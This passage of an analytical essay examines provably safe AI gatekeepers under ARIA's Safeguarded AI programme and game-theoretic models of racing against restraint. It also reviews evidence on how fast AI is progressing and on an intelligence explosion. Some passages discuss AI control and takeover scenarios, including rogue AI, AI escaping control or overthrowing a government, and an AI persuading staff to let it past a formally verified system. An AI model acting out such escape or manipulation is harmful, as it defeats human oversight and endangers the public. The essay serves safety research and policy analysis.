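| The data are free of social bias, or there is a plan to deal with it | Most data are physical measurements, but rules about whom to disconnect first could be unfair |
| Success at large scale would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Saving 1 per cent of a £30 billion national electricity bill would be worth £300 million |

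A simplified grid with invented numbers illustrates what a proof would cover. Engineers allow for demand up to 300 megawatts above the forecast and for the loss of any one power station. The family I contains every combination within these limits. The largest station supplies 1,000 megawatts, so the worst shortfall is 1,300 megawatts. The controller covers shortfalls with 100-megawatt batteries, each of which has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing to respond.

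In the worst case, the chance of a blackout is 12 per cent with 13 charged batteries, 0.8 per cent with 14 and 0.04 per cent with 15. If p is 0.1 per cent, the verifier can accept any controller that always keeps at least 15 batteries charged. The AI can then look for the cheapest way to do so, and nobody has to understand how it chooses.

The proof does not cover the loss of two large power stations at once, which could cause a shortfall of 2,300 megawatts. Engineers could add this case to the family, but they would need at least 23 working batteries plus spares, and the extra batteries might cost more than the AI saves. The calculation also assumes that batteries fail independently. If they all run the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a bad update has disabled every one, the chance of a blackout in the worst case is at least 1 per cent however many batteries there are.

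### The objection from complexity

A grid is unusually orderly, and Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection that many other environments may be too complicated or chaotic to model well enough. They answer first that a world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe for n steps will stay safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

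That bound weakens over long periods. If a grid controller acts every five minutes and ε is 1 in 100,000, the bound is 99.7 per cent for a day but only 35 per cent for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. Daily renewal would improve the yearly figure only if engineers used each day's data to correct the model.

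Their second answer is that an AI could carry out complicated plans against humanity only if it could predict the world reliably. If such an AI is possible, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. I find this only partly convincing. An attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every important way things could go wrong. The AI's predictions might also be in a form nobody could check, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and human understanding may conflict.

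They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world. A world model makes these beliefs explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. This is an advantage over a developer's private judgement, though explicit beliefs can still be false.

Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Engineers can specify a range of possible behaviour and require the proof to hold for all of it, rather than predict exactly what people will do. This works for a power grid, where the range can cover any level of customer demand within certain limits. For a chatbot, the range would have to include users who act on its advice in harmful ways, and hardly any useful chatbot would pass. Dalrymple considers this kind of paralysis, where the AI does nothing, the most likely way for the approach to fail.

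The objection is therefore weak against grid balancing and much stronger against AI that advises, persuades or governs people. ARIA's criteria require settled science and good measurements, which favours the easier cases. Success with a grid would make proofs for other machinery more believable but provide little evidence about systems whose main effects come through human decisions.

### From one domain to the next

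Testing is expensive, and developers have to repeat much of it for each new AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect proofs to become cheaper as developers reuse specifications and verification methods. The savings should be largest within a domain. For example, a second power grid controller can use the first one's world model, but that model wouldn't help plan a clinical trial.

Domains also affect one another. Suppose a second certified AI schedules the charging of electric cars and switches on 2,000 megawatts of chargers when electricity becomes cheap. Its world model treats the grid as an unlimited supply, while the grid controller's model allows demand to exceed the forecast by only 300 megawatts. Each proof is valid under its own model, but together the two systems can cause a blackout.

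Dalrymple wants a common modelling language so that experts can connect such models. For example, they could use an epidemic model to work out how a lockdown would change electricity demand. An appendix to his thesis includes an open question from a 2023 workshop about whether mathematicians can build a safety proof for a whole system from proofs about its parts. Without a way to do this, a growing collection of certified systems could create dangers that no certificate covers.

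The tools can also protect systems that contain no AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI programmers could replace the old software behind power grids and water supplies with versions that provably lack security bugs. They also propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. Each of these would be useful even if nobody certified a general AI system. But attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical behaviour. A proof about software also can't stop an AI from persuading an employee to let it in.

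Companies and governments might skip the proofs and use unconstrained AI. Dalrymple analyses this choice as a two-player game in which winning the race with unconstrained AI that turns out well is worth 1 and an accident is worth 0. With his example values, each player can expect 0.66 if both take the safe route. A player who races while the other takes the safe route can expect 0.51, so neither gains by switching. But if the other player races, the safe route is worth only 0.08 and racing is worth 0.28. Cooperation and a race are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do.

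The result depends heavily on how dangerous the players think unconstrained AI is. Dalrymple's example assumes a 50 per cent chance that it causes an accident. If both players put the chance below about 34 per cent and the other values stay the same, each would do better to leave the safe route even when the other stayed on it.

### The open agency architecture

A certified controller for one grid would not protect the world from a rogue superintelligence. Dalrymple's larger aim was to end the *acute risk period*, the time during which a single badly built AI could still cause a global catastrophe. He outlined a way to do this in December 2022, writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The term "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which recommended giving important tasks to organisations of people and AI systems rather than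 to one opaque AI agent.

The plan depends on several hypotheses. Scientists would have to build a world model that covers enough to end the acute risk period and that people understand as well as existing science. Scientists would also need to define a set of harms whose absence would make humanity's survival very likely. AI would have to find a strategy that passes a formal check against the model. Developers would have to limit how far ahead the AI plans, perhaps to a few decades, so that it does not determine the long-term future.

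Human representatives would review the strategy before deployment. A top-level AI would then direct its execution and give specific tasks to narrower systems with much shorter time limits. At first, the top-level AI would build infrastructure on a planetary scale. Like the build-first strategy, this plan relies on one very consequential launch, but the AI would have a limited term and would only have to keep the world safe while people worked on a more ambitious form of alignment.

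Davidad hoped that any false hypothesis would become apparent before deployment, so that the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible if nobody can find a proof, because the project would stop, but less plausible if the world model contains a mistake that nobody notices until the AI acts on it.

In the discussion under the post, he called the plan a compromise motivated by short timelines and insufficient progress on alignment theory. Expecting dangerous AI soon can therefore be a reason to support staged work, as long as the available years seem to be enough.

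In March 2024 he added a note that his ARIA thesis had largely replaced this draft, though he still considered the programme an open agency architecture. The thesis still has a global aim, since one eventual use of its certified systems is to defend humanity against rogue AI. The grid and the clinical trial would show that the method works, and their profits would give people a reason to continue.

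### Results from ARIA's application projects

*Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explained the open agency architecture in detail in April 2023. In a later comment under it, Segerie regretted that after two years he still knew of no public prototype, even for a simple video game. He called this his main reason for not recommending more such plans to policymakers.

ARIA's £59 million programme was meant to provide stronger evidence. Dalrymple designed it to answer people who doubt that anyone can formally specify safety in the real world, that provably safe AI can compete with ordinary AI, or that anyone would use it. To answer the last doubt, an organisation would have to keep a certified system in everyday use.

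Most of the projects listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page are theoretical. The 22 theory projects cover subjects such as the mathematics of uncertainty and the certification of AI agents. For applications, ARIA invited proposals in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. In the first, preparatory phase, teams would find out what customers needed, begin to collect data and design tests for comparing new controllers with existing ones.

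ARIA says one group is working with industrial partners on AI that could reduce costs and deliver more drugs on time. Neither account reports a measured saving, a certified controller that outperformed an existing one, or a system in everyday use. The teams may have achieved more than ARIA describes, but these accounts do not yet show that certified systems save enough to cover their cost.

ARIA also cancelled the part of the programme that would have given a non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose gatekeeper. This was part of a shift in 2025 towards mathematical tools and cybersecurity, which ARIA attributed to the rapid advance of frontier AI.

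## How much time the staged strategy needs

The staged strategy needs years in which nobody runs a dangerous AI, and a company or government that holds back for that long may fall behind one that doesn't. Dalrymple uses a two-player game to estimate how many years of restraint two rivals might accept.

Each player chooses once. A player who chooses *safe design* uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, such as those from the gatekeeper workflow. A player who chooses *mainstream* AI accepts no such limit. Safe design restricts its users for T years, the time they need to end the acute risk period. During those years they get only a fraction α₀ of the value that mainstream AI would have given them, and afterwards they get all of it. Over the whole future, they keep this share of mainstream AI's value:

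α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

The discount factor γ is the value today of £1 received a year from now. A share γ^T of the total value arrives after year T, and the remaining 1 − γ^T arrives before it.

In the published example, T is 10 years, α₀ is 16.9 per cent and γ is 1/1.0533, which comes from a US interest rate of 5.33 per cent. So about 59.5 per cent of the value arrives after the tenth year, and the players keep all of it. They also keep 16.9 per cent of the remaining 40.5 per cent, or about 7 per cent of the total, so α is about 66 per cent.

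### The four payoffs

In the game, an accident is worth 0, winning a mainstream race that ends well is worth 1, and losing such a race is worth 0.1. Dalrymple set the chance of an accident at 50 per cent for mainstream AI and 0.6 per cent for safe design. He gave a safe player a 5 per cent chance of beating a mainstream rival, and assumed that players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. He also assumed that a safe winner shares the benefits, so the loser gets at least 99 per cent as much as the winner.

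| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Calculation | Player's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.657) | 0.66 |
| Safe | Mainstream | 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | Safe | 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 | 0.51 |
| Mainstream | Mainstream | 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) | 0.28 |

Game theorists call a game with these two stable outcomes, "all safe" and "all mainstream", a *stag hunt*. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

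Both players prefer the safe outcome, but each has to trust the other. With the published payoffs, a player does better by choosing safe design only if the rival is at least 57 per cent likely to choose it too. Dalrymple did not publish this figure or the other thresholds that come from changing his numbers; they are calculated from his formulas.

### How long the players would wait

"All safe" stays stable as long as α is above about 51 per cent. With α₀ at 16.9 per cent, α falls to that level when T reaches about 17 years, and with α₀ at 5 per cent, when T reaches about 14 years. These results fit Dalrymple's 15-year limit and his requirement that safe design yield more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value along the way. But a plan that only just met both limits would fail, because a 15-year wait requires an α₀ of about 9 per cent.

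A high enough α₀ would remove the time limit. If certified systems gave their users just over half the value of mainstream AI every year, the players could wait indefinitely. A certified power grid or clinical trial that makes money therefore makes a long period of restraint easier to accept.

The players' patience matters even more. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, "all safe" stays stable for up to about 91 years. At 10 per cent, which an investor in a risky company might well demand, the limit falls to about nine and a half years, so the players would reject even the ten-year plan. Dalrymple chose 5.33 per cent to reflect the time preference of large flows of capital, but a government and a start-up could have very different discount rates.

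Players act on their beliefs about T and α₀, which may be wrong. Dalrymple marked three cases on a chart, and his formulas give the trust each case requires.

| Case | T | α₀ | α | Trust in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What players believe now | 30 years | 3% | 23% | No amount is enough |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 54% | 87% |
| The true position after a successful programme | 10 years | 16.9% | 66% | 57% |

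In the first case, both players would rather race than wait together, so neither would gain from an agreement to wait. A successful programme would move them to the second case, where "all safe" is stable but a small doubt about the rival is enough to start a race. Restraint would not become much easier until the players' beliefs matched their actual situation.

Between the first two cases, the players face a *prisoner's dilemma*. If T is 20 years and α₀ is 6 per cent, each player gets 0.39 when both wait and 0.28 when both race, but a player who races alone gets 0.49. An agreement to wait would need inspections and penalties, because trust alone would not be enough.

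### The assumed risk of an accident

The 50 per cent accident risk is a guess, not an estimate from evidence. Dalrymple called it "minimally confident", because a guess of 50 per cent can't be more than 50 percentage points from the truth, while any other guess could be. Some experts hold a similar view, including the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), who in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. But the game depends on what its players believe, and those players would be the companies and governments building AI.

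Even someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent may do better by racing, since a ten-year wait is stable only when the believed risk is above about 34 per cent. Greater patience also lowers this threshold. In Dalrymple's other chart, which varies the accident risk at a discount rate of 1 per cent, "all safe" remains stable until the believed risk falls below about 9 per cent.

However, fear of an accident is hardly ever enough to end a race. With the published values, "all mainstream" stays stable until the accident risk exceeds about 93 per cent. Racing against a safe rival raises the overall chance of an accident from 0.6 to about 48 per cent, but stopping while the rival continues only lowers it from 50 to about 48 per cent.

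*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the second situation as the general case. In its model, the same catastrophic risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so the size of the disaster does not affect whether anyone waits. This describes a race already under way reasonably well, but it poorly describes two players who are both holding back, since either could still prevent most of the risk.

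The exact value of the 0.6 per cent risk for safe design matters little. "All safe" would stay stable even if certified systems had a 24 per cent chance of causing an accident, although few people would call such systems safe.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same kind of payoff tables and warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. In Dalrymple's game, even the order depends on uncertain numbers, because a modest change in the believed accident risk makes racing alone worth more than waiting together.

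### More players and repeated choices

AI development has more than two serious competitors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues in which any number of competitors each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows progress, so each competitor has a reason to cut it, and each cut encourages the others to cut theirs.

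Extra players barely change what a lone racer could gain in Dalrymple's game, but they make it harder for a developer to trust that all its rivals will hold back. Suppose there are six developers, and one racer is enough to give everybody the payoffs of a race. To be 57 per cent sure that all five rivals will hold back, a developer must be about 89 per cent sure of each one, if their choices are independent.

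Real developers can also change course every month, and some models allow for this. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), pairs of teams compete over many rounds, and the chance of a disaster grows with the number of times the winner has skipped safety measures. Repeated rounds can encourage restraint because a developer can start cautiously, watch its rivals and respond.

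Restraint should also get easier as the end approaches. After five years of a ten-year plan, the players have only five years of reduced value left, so α has risen from 66 to 81 per cent. "All safe" then holds unless they put the accident risk below about 20 per cent, compared with 34 per cent at the start. This assumes that the work is on schedule. If the players learn in year five that they still need fifteen years, restraint is harder than when they began.

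*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full-speed development. Once the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow as the gap widens. The firms may race, or they may pace themselves, with the leader pausing until safety research or its rival catches up.

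If the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk only pacing is. Dalrymple's main result, that restraint and a race can both be stable under the same conditions, therefore doesn't depend on his assumption of a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research and greater patience among firms favour pacing, but racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as full-speed development.

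Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide what its newest AI can do until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The players in Dalrymple's game can't do this, because each chooses only once.

### Where takeoff speed would enter

In Dalrymple's game, T measures how long the safety work takes. The formulas don't include takeoff speed, but a takeoff would affect the game through the safe player's chance of winning, the loser's share and the years available.

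*To regulate or not* (2019) models a related kind of speed, in which teams that follow safety rules work at speed 1 and teams that ignore them work at a higher speed s. If a team's chance of winning were proportional to its speed, the 5 per cent in Dalrymple's example would mean that mainstream developers were 19 times as fast as safe ones. That ratio is plausible if AI quickly improves itself and certification keeps the safe player out of the feedback loop, but far too pessimistic if certification only adds a few months to each product.

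In a sudden, local takeoff, a safe player would have almost no chance against a mainstream rival, and the loser might keep nothing. In a gradual takeoff, the safe player could stay competitive, and the loser could still have a valuable business. If T and α₀ stay at their published values, invented values for the other quantities in these two cases give very different results.

| Takeoff | Safe player's chance against a mainstream rival | Share the loser of a mainstream race keeps | Trust in the rival needed |
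|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and local | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Published example | 5% | 10% | 57% |
| Gradual | 25% | 50% | 16% |

"All safe" is stable in every row, so a sudden takeoff does not by itself destroy the agreement. A gradual takeoff makes it much less dangerous to be the only player who keeps the agreement. If the safe player's chance rose to about 31 per cent and the loser still kept half, "all mainstream" would stop being stable, and one player could end a race by leaving it.

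But a gradual takeoff could make the players more confident that they can control mainstream AI. If this lowered their estimate of the accident risk from 50 to 20 per cent, racing against a safe rival would be in their interest again. People who expect gradual progress therefore can't assume that it helps an agreement unless developers stay worried.

### Hardening before dangerous AI arrives

The game has no deadline. It covers whether the players would accept T years of restraint, but somebody outside the agreement might build a dangerous AI before those years are over. A simple condition describes the deadline:

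H ≤ D + R

H is the number of years people need to harden infrastructure and institutions. D is the number of years until dangerous AI arrives if nobody slows its development, and R is the number of years by which an agreement delays it. If H is 10 and D is 4, R must be at least 6. If D is 12, the strategy needs no agreement.

Recent statements suggest a small D. According to Mint's *'We will be outcompeted'*, Dalrymple warned in January 2026 that the world "may not have time" to get ahead of the risks. He thought machines might do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people within five years. Häggström (2026) reports in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that in November 2026 Christiano considered it plausible that AI systems could escape control and overthrow a government within 6 to 12 months, though he stressed how uncertain this was. If D is one year and H is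 still 10, R has to be nine. Christiano has long leaned towards gradual progress, so expecting a gradual takeoff doesn't guarantee much time before dangerous AI.

AI companies now discuss far shorter delays. Amodei has proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, for a rule that starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Even five months is only about a fourteenth of the six years in the example.

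Lifland thinks that making the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, and probably international coordination, because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. Nora Ammann, who took over ARIA's programme, wrote in the 2026 edition of Dalrymple's thesis that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

Reducing H is the other way to meet the condition, and ARIA's turn towards cybersecurity fits this aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall as an early demonstration, partly because developers get feedback much faster in information technology. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for data they once sent through dedicated wires, so a secure firewall could protect many of them at once. But it would protect only their connections,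 and H has to include everything else an attacker could use.

AI could shorten H much further if useful systems arrive early enough. Suppose hardening takes ten years at today's pace, but after two years AI triples the pace. The remaining eight years of work then take two years and eight months, and H falls to about 4.7 years. With D at 4, the agreement has to cover only about eight months. If takeoff is sudden and the useful AI arrives together with the dangerous AI in year four, H is still 10 at the deadline, and the agreement has to cover six years.

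## How sudden AI progress has been so far

The more sudden AI progress is, the less help people can get from useful AI before dangerous AI arrives. By autumn 2026, researchers had several years of data on how fast AI was improving, whether it had jumped above its earlier trends, and how far the leading company was ahead of its rivals. They also had records of other technologies going back centuries.

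### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) surveys cases where a technology may have improved suddenly. It measures each jump as Grace does, by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

The researchers looked for inventions that people think of as sudden, such as the cotton gin. For each one they chose something they could measure over time, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. Suppose a record of 600 units had been rising by 2 units a year and reached 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump *large* if it was worth at least 100 years, and *robust* if, in their judgement, it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

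The researchers examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them (32 per cent). The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of messages across the ocean by the equivalent of about 2,000 years of earlier progress. Whether the researchers found a jump often depended on what they measured. Nuclear weapons increased the energy per kilogram of explosive by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of earlier progress, but the researchers found no clear improvement in energy per dollar.

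Two of the cases were about AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rate in an image recognition contest won in 2012 by AlexNet, a neural network that helped start the deep learning boom. AlexNet's result is weak evidence, because the researchers had only two earlier years of the contest to compare it with.

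The 32 per cent figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about 4 of the 50 technologies on its list, or 8 per cent, would show a large and robust jump.

Neither percentage is the chance of a jump in AI within the next few years. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per thousand years of each trend, and 1.4 per cent of new data points were such jumps. If an AI test produced 20 new record scores in five years, the chance of a large, robust jump would be 0.5 per cent using the rate per year and 25 per cent using the rate per data point.

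The survey's 100-year threshold also suits slow technologies better than AI. If AI capability doubles every four months, even ten years of progress is a billionfold improvement. A one-year jump, or an 8-fold improvement, would be far too small to count in the survey, but it might use up all the time a developer had set aside for testing.

The survey is more useful as evidence about what causes jumps. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that jumps usually come from a switch to a physically different method, as when telegraph cables replaced ships for carrying messages. They can also happen in a neglected field. Few people were working on powered flight when the Wright brothers made several breakthroughs in quick succession. AI companies now spend so much that neglect is unlikely to cause a jump in AI, but finding a missing ingredient could still cause one.

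Some trends also became much steeper without a large jump. In 1956, a British jet called the Fairey Delta 2 raised the airspeed record by only 19 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. But afterwards the record rose by 129 miles an hour per year instead of 16. The best-measured trends in AI have steepened in a similar way.

### The length of tasks

METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's *time horizon*.

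| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The last two come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

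The horizon grew about 17-fold in the 23 months between the first two models and about 12-fold in the next 12 months. In January METR calculated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a doubling time of about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. Progress is fast in calendar time on either estimate. People used one-hour agents before 12-hour agents arrived, but they had only a year to learn from them.

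METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon, and considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To make the estimate, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes nearly all of them, its score depends on the few longest tasks, and a model with a 20-hour horizon can look much like one with a 200-hour horizon. A jump among the most capable models might therefore go unnoticed until METR has longer tasks, which are slow to make because somebody has to time people doing them.

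### A broad index

The Epoch Capabilities Index has not reached a similar limit. The research institute Epoch AI builds it from 37 AI tests, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on this index grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The pace has stayed roughly the same since, with a rise of about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Steady linear growth on this index still means exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency. If each point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, gaining 15 points a year requires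 efficiency to grow eightfold each year, or double every four months.

Claude Mythos Preview may have jumped above the line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that it brought more than eight months of normal progress on the index within two months. By AI Impacts' method, that is a jump of at least six months. The essay cautions that Anthropic may have trained an unusually large model, which would make the gain a one-off, and that the score relied on Anthropic's own tests, on which its models may do better than on Epoch's.

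By September the best score was within about a point of a line that starts at GPT-5's score and rises 15 points a year. If Mythos Preview was a jump, it did not start a visibly steeper trend. But even a jump equal to six months of progress could do harm if it came shortly before the critical threshold. A developer who expected eight months and four new models before the threshold would have only two months and one model left.

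### A leap on one test

The scores on ARC-AGI-3 look much more like a jump. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, released this test in March 2026. Each task puts an AI in an unfamiliar game-like environment, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by itself. People can solve every environment.

The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5 per cent at first. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Epoch's index stayed close to its earlier trend during the same months.

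Test scores can jump suddenly when a task needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose a test has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins the attempt, and each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |

The model becomes more reliable by the same factor each time, but its score stays near zero for a while and then rises steeply. Most such leaps don't show up in a broad index because they happen at different times on different tests. A 62-point rise on one test raises a simple average of 37 tests by less than two points. Epoch combines its tests in a more complicated way, but a leap on one of them still has a limited effect.

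A model's score also depends on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent came from ARC Prize's standard setup, which does not favour any company. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent in a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Both scores belong to the same model, so the difference is not progress over time, but it suggests that a jump could happen without new training if a developer added better software to a model that thousands of people already use.

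### AI's share of AI research

None of these tests measures how much AI is speeding up its own development, the feedback that Good and Yudkowsky expected to cause a sudden takeoff. Only the companies that build AI have direct evidence on this. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research its model Claude was doing.

Anthropic measured Claude's autonomy on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at this level rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude did at least large parts of the task under close direction. It did not have full autonomy in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

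Anthropic produced the figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators. Until they have checked the figures, the figures are more reliable about the direction of the change than about its size.

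Claude may also have improved less than the rise suggests. A task moves up to "leads" once a person no longer has to direct it closely, so a modest gain in reliability can move many tasks at about the same time, as it can on ARC-AGI-3.

The 26 per cent share is also a poor measure of speed. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time for another 64 per cent of the work, the work would go about 2.4 times as fast. Progress would speed up by less if researchers then had to wait for experiments.

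Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that AI had not doubled the company's overall pace of progress, and that a doubling would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, criticises this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood guesses that making researchers' work five times as fast would be enough to double the pace. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported applied to all of the company's research, the pace would already be close to double.

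If the pace at the leading companies had doubled, the best score on Epoch's index, an outside measure, should have been rising by about 30 points a year. It was rising by only about 16, so the engineers' fourfold gain probably did not carry over to research as a whole. But most of the increase in Claude's share came after February, and companies take months to develop a model, so any effect may appear only in later models.

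### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine what this feedback could lead to in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group of more than 20 includes the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They call the progress of the last few years "rapid but largely steady". An intelligence explosion would instead compress years of advances into months or less. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that AI research has not yet reached the threshold for this, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

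Chan and colleagues begin by estimating how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models produce, every day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than present systems, which may be optimistic.

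They then calculate how fast progress could become once AI does all the research. Using Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates from past data, they find that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, which corresponds to a p of about 1.4 in the growth equation. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

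The early part of such an explosion would be hard to recognise, as with the curves of the growth equation. After eight months, software quality would be 4 times its starting level, compared with 3.4 times if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months, a difference of only about one point on Epoch's index. After 17 months, quality would be 512 times its starting level, compared with 14 times on the steady path.

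The calculation depends heavily on Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down rather than accelerate. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better algorithms may have come from more chips. The calculation also assumes that neither computing power nor data limits the research.

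Training time could also be an obstacle. By the third doubling, software quality would have to double in 2.6 months, but a large training run can take three months or more. Developers could keep improving a finished model instead of training a new one, though Chan and colleagues are unsure how much this would achieve.

They also cite a tentative extrapolation of METR's data in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. The result depends heavily on how quickly the time horizon doubles. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach about six working weeks by June 2028 if it doubled every seven months, ten months of work if it doubled every four, and four years if it doubled every three.

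Chan and colleagues' case for an explosion is therefore much less certain than their account of progress so far. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their algorithms improve and how they divide their computing power. Otherwise, companies could automate a substantial part of their research without outsiders knowing.

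### How close the competitors are

The lead among AI companies has been small and has moved from one company to another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, reported in June that Anthropic's best model was nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's on its Intelligence Index. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, published on 7 September, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points. Later that month, Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead with 58. The firm revised its index over the summer, so the June lead and the September scores are not exactly comparable. OpenAI overtook Anthropic for the best score on ARC-AGI-3 between July and September.

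*Open models*, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that they are four months behind the best closed models. If capability doubles every four months, the best closed models are about twice as capable as the best open ones. Hanson's expectation that improvements would spread between rivals has held up well so far, and no company has pulled as far ahead as a local takeoff requires.

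However, public comparisons can miss part of a company's lead because companies use new models internally before releasing them. In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). If a company kept its best research assistant to itself, public scores could look close while its real lead grew.

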